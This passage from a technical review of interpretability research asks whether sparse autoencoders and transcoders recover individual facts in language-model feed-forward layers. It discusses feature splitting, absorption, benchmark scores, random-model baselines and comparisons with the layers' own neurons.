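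A dictionary may cover fewer concepts than it has features. Some concepts vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by assigning ever more features to small arcs of the circle. In a simulation with one very common concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped lowering the loss.

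*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs on image models and found no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in few of the photographs. It also warns that larger dictionaries offer more chances for a feature to match a concept by accident, so an increase in the number of matched concepts may be partly due to chance.

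Many specific concepts have features. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched terms from different knowledge databases by comparing the features they activate in Gemma 2 9B, giving rare features more weight. One or two features, such as one for terms related to mass, usually accounted for a match. Features active on less than 0.1% of tokens supplied 87–94% of the similarity, but the weighting favours such features by design, and 0.1% is a high cutoff for "rare" when studying obscure facts.

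### One concept, several features

The smallest of the three SAEs trained on Claude had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had already described this effect, called feature splitting, in their one-layer model. Because of it, treating each feature in the largest SAE as a separate item of knowledge would count one city eleven times.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how many of a larger SAE's features represent information that a smaller one misses. Using SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the sum now included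 it twice. They found many features of both kinds, so small SAEs are incomplete, but large ones also use features for concepts that small ones already cover.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active at a time.

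The same could happen with three cities and three relations, such as country, river and mayor, giving nine features, one for each pair. One of them would be active exactly when the text is about which country Paris is in. It would look like a feature for a fact even if the model represents the city and the relation separately and has not yet retrieved "France".

### A general feature that stays silent

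*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". The SAE had another feature for "short", whose decoder direction also contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from this feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

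This is called feature absorption. In ordinary splitting, a concept divides into narrower features that are easy to identify and together cover it, such as one for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a small l. In absorption, the general feature still seems to cover the whole concept, but it has exceptions that aren't apparent from its name.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption when one concept always occurs with another. Take a model that represents "in France" as the direction (1,0) and "Paris" as (0,1). Leaving out what is specific to Lyon, the vector is (1,0) at "Lyon" and (1,1) at "Paris". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

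| Dictionary | Active at "Lyon" | Active at "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | France | France and Paris |
| With absorption | France | Paris, which writes (1,1) |

In the second dictionary, the France feature has the encoder (1,−1), so its activation is 1 at "Lyon" and 0 at "Paris". As a result, one fewer feature is active whenever text mentions Paris.

The model represents the country in the same way for Paris and Lyon, but the France feature is active on Lyon and not on Paris. Someone looking for the fact that Paris is in France could therefore draw either of two wrong conclusions. They might see that the France feature is inactive on Paris and conclude that the model has not connected Paris with France. Or they might switch off the Paris feature, see that "France" disappears, and conclude that the fact has its own unit.

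Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs, but training a transcoder also favors absorption. Suppose earlier layers have identified the country, and the layer under study adds that French cities use the euro. With absorption, the Paris feature writes "euro" and the general feature for French cities does not activate at "Paris". The transcoder then seems to contain a stored fact about Paris, although the layer applies a rule about France. Changing the country in the layer's input while keeping the city the same would reveal the difference, because the layer's output would change but the Paris feature's activation would not.

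Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones, so a dictionary wide enough for rare concepts is also more prone to it. Absorption is easy to overlook because researchers usually check whether a concept is present when its feature is active. Checking whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present requires finding the concept in ordinary text. When Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 short passages, it found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

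### What the reconstruction error holds

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no feature of its own if a combination of other features represents it. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction error contains whatever no combination of features can express.

If an SAE lacks a feature for a direction *d* of length one and otherwise works perfectly, its error on a vector *x* is (x · d)d. This is a linear function of *x*, so a fixed matrix can compute it. Other failures, such as a feature that activates on the wrong input, generally produce errors that no fixed matrix can predict. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used this difference to study the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The best matrix explained between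 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE.

As dictionaries became wider at the same L0, the linear part of the error shrank, but the nonlinear part stayed about constant in the middle layers. The concepts that a wider dictionary would learn therefore seem to be in the linear part. Consistent with this, an SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well than an SAE trained on the linear part did, and its features were less interpretable. Making dictionaries wider may never remove the nonlinear error.

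Engels and colleagues did not test whether the error contains rare facts, but a rough calculation suggests that rare facts make up little of it on average. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens and accounts for 10% of the vector's variance on those tokens. A hundred million such concepts would together account for only 1% of the variance over all tokens, whereas Claude's SAEs left up to 35% unexplained. But even if the average error is low, the error on a token where a rare fact matters could contain most of what the model knows about that fact.

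Tests on artificial vectors also show that low reconstruction error does not reliably indicate good coverage. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known directions, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the directions best even though their reconstruction errors were relatively high. In these SAEs, the first features must also reconstruct the vector without the later ones.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the usual data activated more SAE features and often had larger reconstruction errors. Rare knowledge could be one reason, but unusual wording or formatting might have the same effect.

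### Entities, attributes and links

A feature for Paris is not a feature for the fact that Paris is in France. A dictionary could represent the city and the country without representing the connection. What a feature does when someone switches it off helps to tell the possibilities apart:

| Kind of feature | Where it is active | What switching it off should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (Paris) | "Paris" but not "Lyon" | The country, river and mayor of Paris |
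| Attribute (in France) | "Paris" and "Lyon" | The country of both cities |
| Link (Paris is in France) | "Paris" but not "Lyon" | The country of Paris but not its river or mayor |

Only the link is a fact, but the entity feature and the link feature are active in the same places, so they cannot be told apart by reading the texts on which they are active. The borough count relied on reading such texts. Its figure of 60% concerns features for boroughs and does not measure how many facts about those boroughs have features.

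Entity features can also contain attributes. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The direction for Einstein thus overlaps with the one for Germany, but this does not show which layer, if any, retrieved the country.

A transcoder could show which output a layer adds for Paris, but its training also discourages separate link features. Suppose a layer stores the country, river and mayor of Paris as three separate facts and recalls all of them at every mention of the city. Three link features would have to be active each time. A single Paris feature that writes the sum of the three outputs would produce the same result with a third of the active features, so the sparsity penalty favours the entity feature. Link features are more likely later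 in the text, where the model has already read which relation is relevant.

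## Evidence from interpretability benchmarks

Benchmarks give a whole dictionary a few scores, which makes it easy to compare methods, whereas looking for features one concept at a time requires a list of concepts. The standard collection, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), applied eight kinds of score to over 200 SAEs. It can also be applied to transcoders and to a layer's own neurons, because they too have activations and output vectors. On most of these scores, neurons do nearly as well as the dictionaries meant to improve on them.

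### What the scores measure

Automated interpretation measures how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. A language model reads texts in which the activating tokens are marked and writes a description, such as "terms related to accounting". Karvonen and colleagues then give a second model the description and 14 other texts, four that activate the feature and ten random ones. The second model guesses which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct guesses. A model that always guessed "inactive" would score about 10/14, or 0.71, which is a better baseline than 0.5.

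Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a document or a person's profession from a biography. For each task, researchers select the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. They train a simple classifier on these features and measure its accuracy on new texts.

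The absorption score looks for general features that stay inactive on some of the cases they should cover. It uses the first letters of words. If *p* is the direction that indicates a word starting with S, the score compares how much the main features for S and other features contribute along *p*:

absorption = other features / (other features + main features)

In the earlier example with France and Paris, the general France feature supplies the whole France direction at "Lyon", so absorption is 0. In the dictionary with absorption, the Paris feature supplies the whole direction at "Paris", so absorption is 1. Other features count towards absorption only if their directions are similar enough to *p* and they supply a large enough share. A concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons can therefore get a perfect absorption score of 0.

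Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, designed a test that involves facts. A model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and researchers replace the values of some features at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". If the model now answers "Asia", those features encode the city's continent. The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same replacement. The cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two scores. Changing nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, or 0.5 overall.

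### Transcoders against SAEs

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same data and models, including Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B. They scored the features with three forms of automated interpretation. In detection, a judge model picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

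Transcoder features scored higher than SAE features on interpretability, and the extra matrix in skip transcoders did not make the features less interpretable. Sparse probing gave similar results for SAEs and transcoders, and the absorption results were too noisy to rank them. Transcoders therefore showed an advantage only in how easily a language model can describe their features. Paulo and colleagues did not test whether the features match what the layer stores.

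### Scoring the layer's own keys and values

Ye and colleagues added the comparison that was missing from most of this work. They scored neurons as features in five models, and the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B include both an SAE and a transcoder. Each of these has about 16,000 features, while the layer has 9,216 neurons. For one version, they kept only the ten most active neurons on each token. They also scored a randomly initialised model:

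| Score | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| RAVEL isolation (higher is better) | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
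| RAVEL cause (higher is better) | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated that two automated interpretation scores must differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. By that standard, the SAE in this comparison is tied with both the transcoder and the top ten neurons. The transcoder is barely ahead of the top ten neurons, and only the full set of neurons is clearly behind. The threshold is a rough guide, since Chanin's SAE was trained on the residual stream.

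Ignoring weak activations thus removes most of the neurons' disadvantage, although the neurons are the same. The pattern is similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the SAE scores 0.82, all neurons score 0.75 and the top ten score 0.81. But the top ten neurons are easy to describe partly because they leave out so much of the layer's output. In Gemma, they account for only 16% of its variance, compared with 64% for the transcoder.

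The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues write that two of the 14 test texts activate the feature, whereas Karvonen and colleagues describe four. With two, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.86, higher than any method in the table. With four, it would score 0.71, the same as the full set of neurons.

The neurons' perfect absorption score is also weak evidence in their favour, because the random model, which has learned nothing about spelling, scores almost as well. Information about first letters may be spread across too many neurons for the test to detect absorption.

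The SAE's clearest advantage was in spurious correlation removal, where it scored 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the transcoder and 0.04 for all neurons. In this test, researchers train a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and check whether removing a few features corrects it. Chanin advises against using this test. On artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

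Ye and colleagues used only one width for each dictionary, but Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally did better on automated interpretation and worse on absorption. A wider transcoder might therefore come closer to the neurons on automated interpretation and fall further behind them on absorption.

### Why no method could change a fact

On RAVEL, every method changed the chosen attribute in at most 1.2% of cases, so the results are almost what one would get by changing nothing. A replacement that hardly affects the model will hardly disturb other attributes either. When the cause score is near zero, a high isolation score is therefore little evidence that neurons keep attributes apart, although Ye and colleagues interpret it that way.

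This is probably because a single feed-forward layer has little control over the answer. Replacing its features at "Paris" leaves in place everything that other layers have added to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues also found that resetting the output of one feed-forward layer generally had a negligible effect. In Chanin's tests, an SAE on the residual stream of the neighbouring layer 12 reached a cause score of 0.676. That SAE was about four times as wide, so the comparison is not exact, but width is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

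A better comparison would replace the layer's entire output at "Paris" with its output at "Tokyo". If that also failed to change the answer, the test would provide little evidence about any dictionary for this layer.

### One person's reading of 200 features

Ye and colleagues also had one of the authors rate features by hand. The rater saw the ten texts that most activated each feature, without being told which method it came from. Features that responded to a particular word or other surface pattern counted as superficial, and features that responded to a broader idea as conceptual. There were 50 features per method, all from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

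| Method | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Of 50 features each, the transcoder had 27 that were interpretable and the SAE had 15, which agrees with the result of Paulo and colleagues. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference. However, ten of the transcoder's twelve additional interpretable features were superficial. The numbers of conceptual features, which are likely to be the most useful for studying knowledge, are too close to rank the methods.

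A second rater might well have given different numbers, and agreement can't be measured with only one rater. The numbers also depend heavily on how strict the standard is. Geva's annotators accepted any pattern that a few of the texts shared, and they found one for every neuron they examined.

The rating may also not have been completely blind. In a separate test, the annotator guessed where features came from and was right for 86% of those from the full set of neurons, compared with 13–28% for the other methods and 25% expected by chance. The annotator recognised the neurons by their small and variable activations, not by what they responded to.

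### Interpretable features in random models

A randomly initialised model has learned no facts, so it can be used to check scores that are supposed to reveal what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights, then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing.

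The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, but in the smallest model the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

This control suggests why random models can score well. Even with random weights, a model starts from the same vector whenever it reads "Paris". An SAE can learn a feature for that token, and "the word Paris" is then an accurate description of the feature. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. They conclude that average interpretation scores can fail to show anything more that SAEs find in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

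A feature for Paris could therefore get a high score in a model that has not learned where Paris is. The random baseline in Ye and colleagues' comparison is more limited, because it uses the random model's neurons. Its score of 0.68 is best compared with the 0.71 for trained neurons. Neither study reports a score for a transcoder trained on a random layer.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE but left the trained language model unchanged. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and the two did about equally well on RAVEL.

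The restriction still allows learning, since training can supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length. With the decoder directions fully frozen, the overall RAVEL score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE. Leaving the model's activations unchanged already scores about 0.5, so learned directions do seem to help on this test. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders.

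### Features without a matching neuron

The transcoder and the neurons scored similarly, but most of the transcoder's features did not resemble any single neuron. Ye and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction with the value vectors of all neurons in the layer. For 66% of the features (10,835 of 16,384), the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.3, and only 3.2% (527) had a match above 0.9. Among the neurons, 41% had no similar feature and 5.7% had a close match.

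They chose these limits by reading the texts that activate matched pairs. Below 0.3, the two members of a pair almost never responded to the same thing, and above 0.9 they did so in over 60% of cases. A feature with low similarity can still be related to the neurons, because a random direction in this model would have a similarity of only about 0.08 to its best match among 9,216 neurons.

The count also leaves out the keys and includes only value vectors that point the same way. A feature that copied a neuron's negative activations would have to write the opposite of the neuron's value, so it would count as unmatched. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare both keys and values, with a threshold of 0.6.

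Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unmatched features. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, which no longer resemble the original value vectors. Or it may have produced features that the layer does not contain.

Splitting a value vector into a few equal parts would not explain the 66%. If the vector is the sum of *m* perpendicular parts of equal length, each part has a cosine similarity of 1/√m with it. With two parts, each similarity is 0.71, and it takes twelve parts to fall below the limit of 0.3. If the parts were unequal, a small one could fall below the limit more easily.

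The same formula applies when a feature combines the values of several neurons. In the three-subject layer, the transcoder's feature for A writes (1,1,0), which has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the values of neurons 1 and 2. A feature that combined twelve neurons equally would count as unmatched even if the layer used that combination. This third possibility is the one to expect if facts are stored across the whole layer.

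The benchmark scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. Automated interpretation and sparse probing depend on which texts activate a feature, so an invented feature can score well if it responds to a clear and useful pattern. The hand ratings have the same problem. The rater judged 14 of 50 sampled unmatched transcoder features and 8 of 50 unmatched neurons to be conceptual, though the published categories for the transcoder features add up to only 43. Reconstruction scores don't distinguish between the explanations either, so doing that would require a test of mechanistic faithfulness.

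### What the scores say about individual facts

Automated interpretation samples features at random, sparse probing uses broad categories, and the absorption test uses spelling. A dictionary could do well on all three without having a feature for any individual fact, or do badly and still have a few features that represent facts accurately.

RAVEL tests many facts at once. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, researchers train one selection of features for each attribute, such as a city's country, and use it for every city. A high score shows that the dictionary generally separates a city's country from its language. Features for "in France" and "in Japan" could achieve this, so a high score does not show that the dictionary has a separate feature for the fact that Paris is in France.

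A dictionary with a separate feature for each fact might even do worse. In one version of the test by Huang and colleagues, some cities do not appear in training. If each of those cities had its own feature for its country, the selection could not learn which features to replace. The attributes also overlap, since changing Paris's country to Japan should normally change its continent to Asia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent two attributes separately, in which case no dictionary could get a perfect score.

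The benchmark also favours well-known facts, because Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. Facts about obscure towns are less likely to be included, although a dictionary of limited width is most likely to miss them.

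## Evidence from comparing features with the layer's own neurons

Ye and colleagues did not settle where the transcoder features without a matching neuron come from. Shabalin and Piotrowski identified the features that copy a neuron, then tested whether the others correspond to anything in the layer. In many late layers, the copies account for more than half of all feature activations. The other features did badly in most of the tests, although some tests would be hard even for a correct feature to pass.

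### Features that copy a neuron

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron. A neuron in a gated layer has two effective keys, so a feature can copy either the neuron's positive activations or its negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually require the encoder and decoder to each have a cosine similarity with the neuron above 0.6 or 0.7. In most transcoders, neuron features form a tight cluster separate from the other features, though the best threshold varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

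They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are some of the results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Their share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
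| Qwen3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The copies are a minority of every dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share grows with the size of the Gemma model because larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders all have the same width.

At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features supply an average of 10–46% of activations in the earlier half of a model and 14–59% in the later half. Their share of the later half exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. Gemma 3 4B is typical, with 22% in the earlier half, 53% in the later half, and almost none in the first few layers. In two transcoders, the share is higher in the earlier half. Neuron features start to become common in Gemma 3 4B around the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL.

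A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the feature is typically active about a third as often as the neuron ranks among the layer's 32 most active neurons. For features whose decoders closely matched a neuron's value, Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active. They used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of the features scored below 0.7, and prediction was poor mainly where the encoder did not match the neuron's key. A matching value is therefore not enough to show that a feature plays the same role as the neuron.

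### Why an earlier count found so few

Differences in method and layer may explain why Ye and colleagues counted only 3.2% of features as matching a neuron, which seems to contradict these figures. Their number is a share of the dictionary, so a feature active once in a million tokens counts as much as one active in every sentence. They also required a similarity of 0.9, did not count copies of negative activations, and chose layer 13 of 26, about where neuron features start to become common in Gemma 3 4B.

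The closest comparison is a cross-layer transcoder for the same model, Gemma 2 2B, with the same number of features per layer. Using a threshold of 0.6, Shabalin and Piotrowski find that 28.7% of its features two-thirds of the way through the model are neuron features, and that these account for 49.3% of activations.

The stricter threshold explains only part of the gap. In a transcoder with 32,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons have a feature with a matching decoder at a threshold of 0.7, and 56% have one at 0.9. Ye and colleagues found a match at 0.9 for only 5.7% of neurons. Width may contribute, because their transcoder has only 16,384 features for 18,432 possible targets (9,216 neurons with two signs each). Nobody seems to have applied both sets of criteria to the same transcoder, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

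Training can also miss neurons that it could have copied. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new layer to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, giving it the same design and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the new layer, and the figure fell to 28.2% when the new layer had half as many neurons. The new layer was more likely to copy neurons with strong activations.

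In both studies, most dictionary features do not copy a neuron. For individual facts, this proportion matters more than the share of activations, because a feature for which country a small town is in would be active too rarely to affect that share. If transcoders recover such facts, they probably do so in features that do not copy a neuron.

### Responses to small changes

One way to test these other features is to change the layer's input slightly and compare how the layer and the transcoder respond. The Jacobian describes these responses for all small changes at once. For a transcoder it is easy to compute, because every active feature contributes its decoder times its encoder:

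J(TC) = Σ(active i) dᵢeᵢᵀ

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the layer's own Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. Transcoders for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models gave similar results, except in the last few layers. Keeping an equal number of the layer's most active neurons, without any training, matched or beat the full transcoder across the late layers.

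Any feature that combines several neurons scores lower on this test, even if it is correct. In the three-subject layer, the transcoder's feature for A returns exactly the right output, but its contribution has a similarity of only 0.71 with the Jacobian of the two active neurons, because it treats them as one unit although each has its own key. The 1/√m rule for value vectors applies here too. If a hundred neurons with perpendicular keys and values contribute equally to a fact, a single feature for that fact scores 0.1, even if the layer is computing nothing else.

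A low score could therefore mean either that the feature is invented or that it summarizes many neurons. In both cases, the feature is a poor guide to how the layer reacts to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger changes, such as replacing one city with another.

### Repeating the training

If a layer has a definite set of units, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once comparing encoders and once comparing decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both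 times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. The shared fraction was lower for wider SAEs, and lower for TopK SAEs than for those with an L1 penalty.

Some of the features without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict the feature's activity with 86.5% accuracy. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE responded to word fragments. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have found the country-name feature.

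Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They called a feature stable if the other run had one whose encoder and decoder both matched it with a similarity above 0.7:

| Features in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
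| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features are stable at every width. Making the dictionary about 30 times wider increases the number of stable features to only a little over twice as many. That final number is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted once per sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders will not yield many more consistent features.

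A less negative result is that the number of stable features that do not copy a neuron (the table's second column minus its last) grows from 2,200 to 11,500. In the widest dictionary, they slightly outnumber the stable features that do, although they are only about 1% of all features that do not copy a neuron.

Transcoders with JumpReLU are an exception. With 262,000 features, they had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of their stable features do not copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these features. The exception is important because the published transcoders for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 that they examined also use JumpReLU.

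Part of the instability may come from short training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to its final quality. The TopK transcoders in the table saw about 490 million tokens each, so a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 490 times, and one that occurs once in a billion would probably not have appeared.

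The design of the SAE matters too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This score is an average over matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the share of features above a threshold.

When a feature fails to reappear in another training run, the subspace it belongs to may still reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. The decoder directions of the unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If an SAE represented small towns like this, information about them would be present in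 every run, but no single feature could be called the unit for one town.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction and prediction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Most unstable features responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. But the researchers measured the effect using ordinary text, where removing a feature for a rare fact would also have almost no effect.

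### Staying near the starting point

Training starts from random encoder directions, so if the data determine what a feature should respond to, its direction should end up far from where it began. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting encoder directions of TopK transcoders with 262,000 features and compared them with the trained ones. For neuron features, the median similarity between the two was close to zero, so training had almost completely replaced the random direction. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and many had similarities above 0.8.

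Neuron features are active more often and so receive more updates, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this did not fully explain the difference. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had moved far, including those that did not copy a neuron. Like the seed test result, this finding is therefore specific to one kind of transcoder.

They then started every encoder at a neuron's key, with a little noise, and trained as usual. The share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Very different sets of keys can thus fit the layer about equally well, and the training objective alone does not determine which set the transcoder learns. A feature's key may therefore partly reflect its starting point.

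Korznikov and colleagues found something similar for SAEs. When they held an SAE's decoder directions near their random starting points, the SAE preserved the model's predictions about as well as an ordinary one, and sometimes better. So a direction that training has barely moved can help with reconstruction, but that is little evidence that the model uses it.

### Preserving predictions and recognising concepts

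Since neuron features pass these tests so well, the neurons themselves might be used instead of transcoders. Keeping only the most active neurons works poorly without correction. In Gemma 3 4B, their output is further from the layer's true output than a constant would be. With the trained correction matrix described earlier, the neurons preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do, but reconstruct the layer's output less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in the other models they compared. Adding further trained terms improved the neurons' reconstruction but not the predictions, from which Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

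That inference is plausible, but the setup gives the neurons an advantage. Their correction is trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as the layer's output, while transcoders are usually trained to preserve only the output. A fairer comparison would give the transcoder a similar correction.

Interpretability results depend on how active the unit is. In one test, a language model saw ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all texts came from the units' strongest activations. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons, as one would expect if their weaker activations mix several meanings.

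Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for the single neuron and the single feature that best recognised each of 113 concepts, including sentiment, programming languages and some factual categories. The best neuron did slightly better on average than the best feature in all eight models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average AUC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for features. Transcoders were consistently better only at recognising particular pairs of words.

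### Two-word phrases

To study this exception, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contained only one of the two words in the relevant place, so a unit for "security" alone would not be enough. For each phrase, they selected the best neuron and the best transcoder feature in the first six layers. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase:

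| Model | Units | Strongest text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Features of a Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | Features of a plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons | 20.1% |

The neurons still contain enough information to identify the phrases. In Gemma 3 4B, no single neuron was dedicated to a phrase, but a classifier that used eight neurons from one layer recognised the phrases with an average AUC of at least 0.98. Gemma 4 does better because it is a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward layers consist of many small networks and have far more neurons in total.

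This result is the most relevant to facts because a fact also depends on a specific combination, such as Paris together with a question about its country. If facts resemble phrases, looking for one neuron per fact will fail, and a transcoder might give the combination its own feature. However, most facts are much rarer than these phrases. Each phrase occurred at least 3,000 times in a sample of a billion tokens, so a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens would be at least 3,000 times rarer.

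Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself has units for these phrases. The two Qwen transcoders recognised phrases about equally well, but one had far more features dedicated to them, so training affects whether a transcoder learns such features. Frequent phrases are also repeated inputs, and Olah's absolute-value transcoder learned a feature the layer did not have when an input was repeated. A clear description of a feature is weak evidence by itself, because a transcoder for a random layer might well learn phrases too. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

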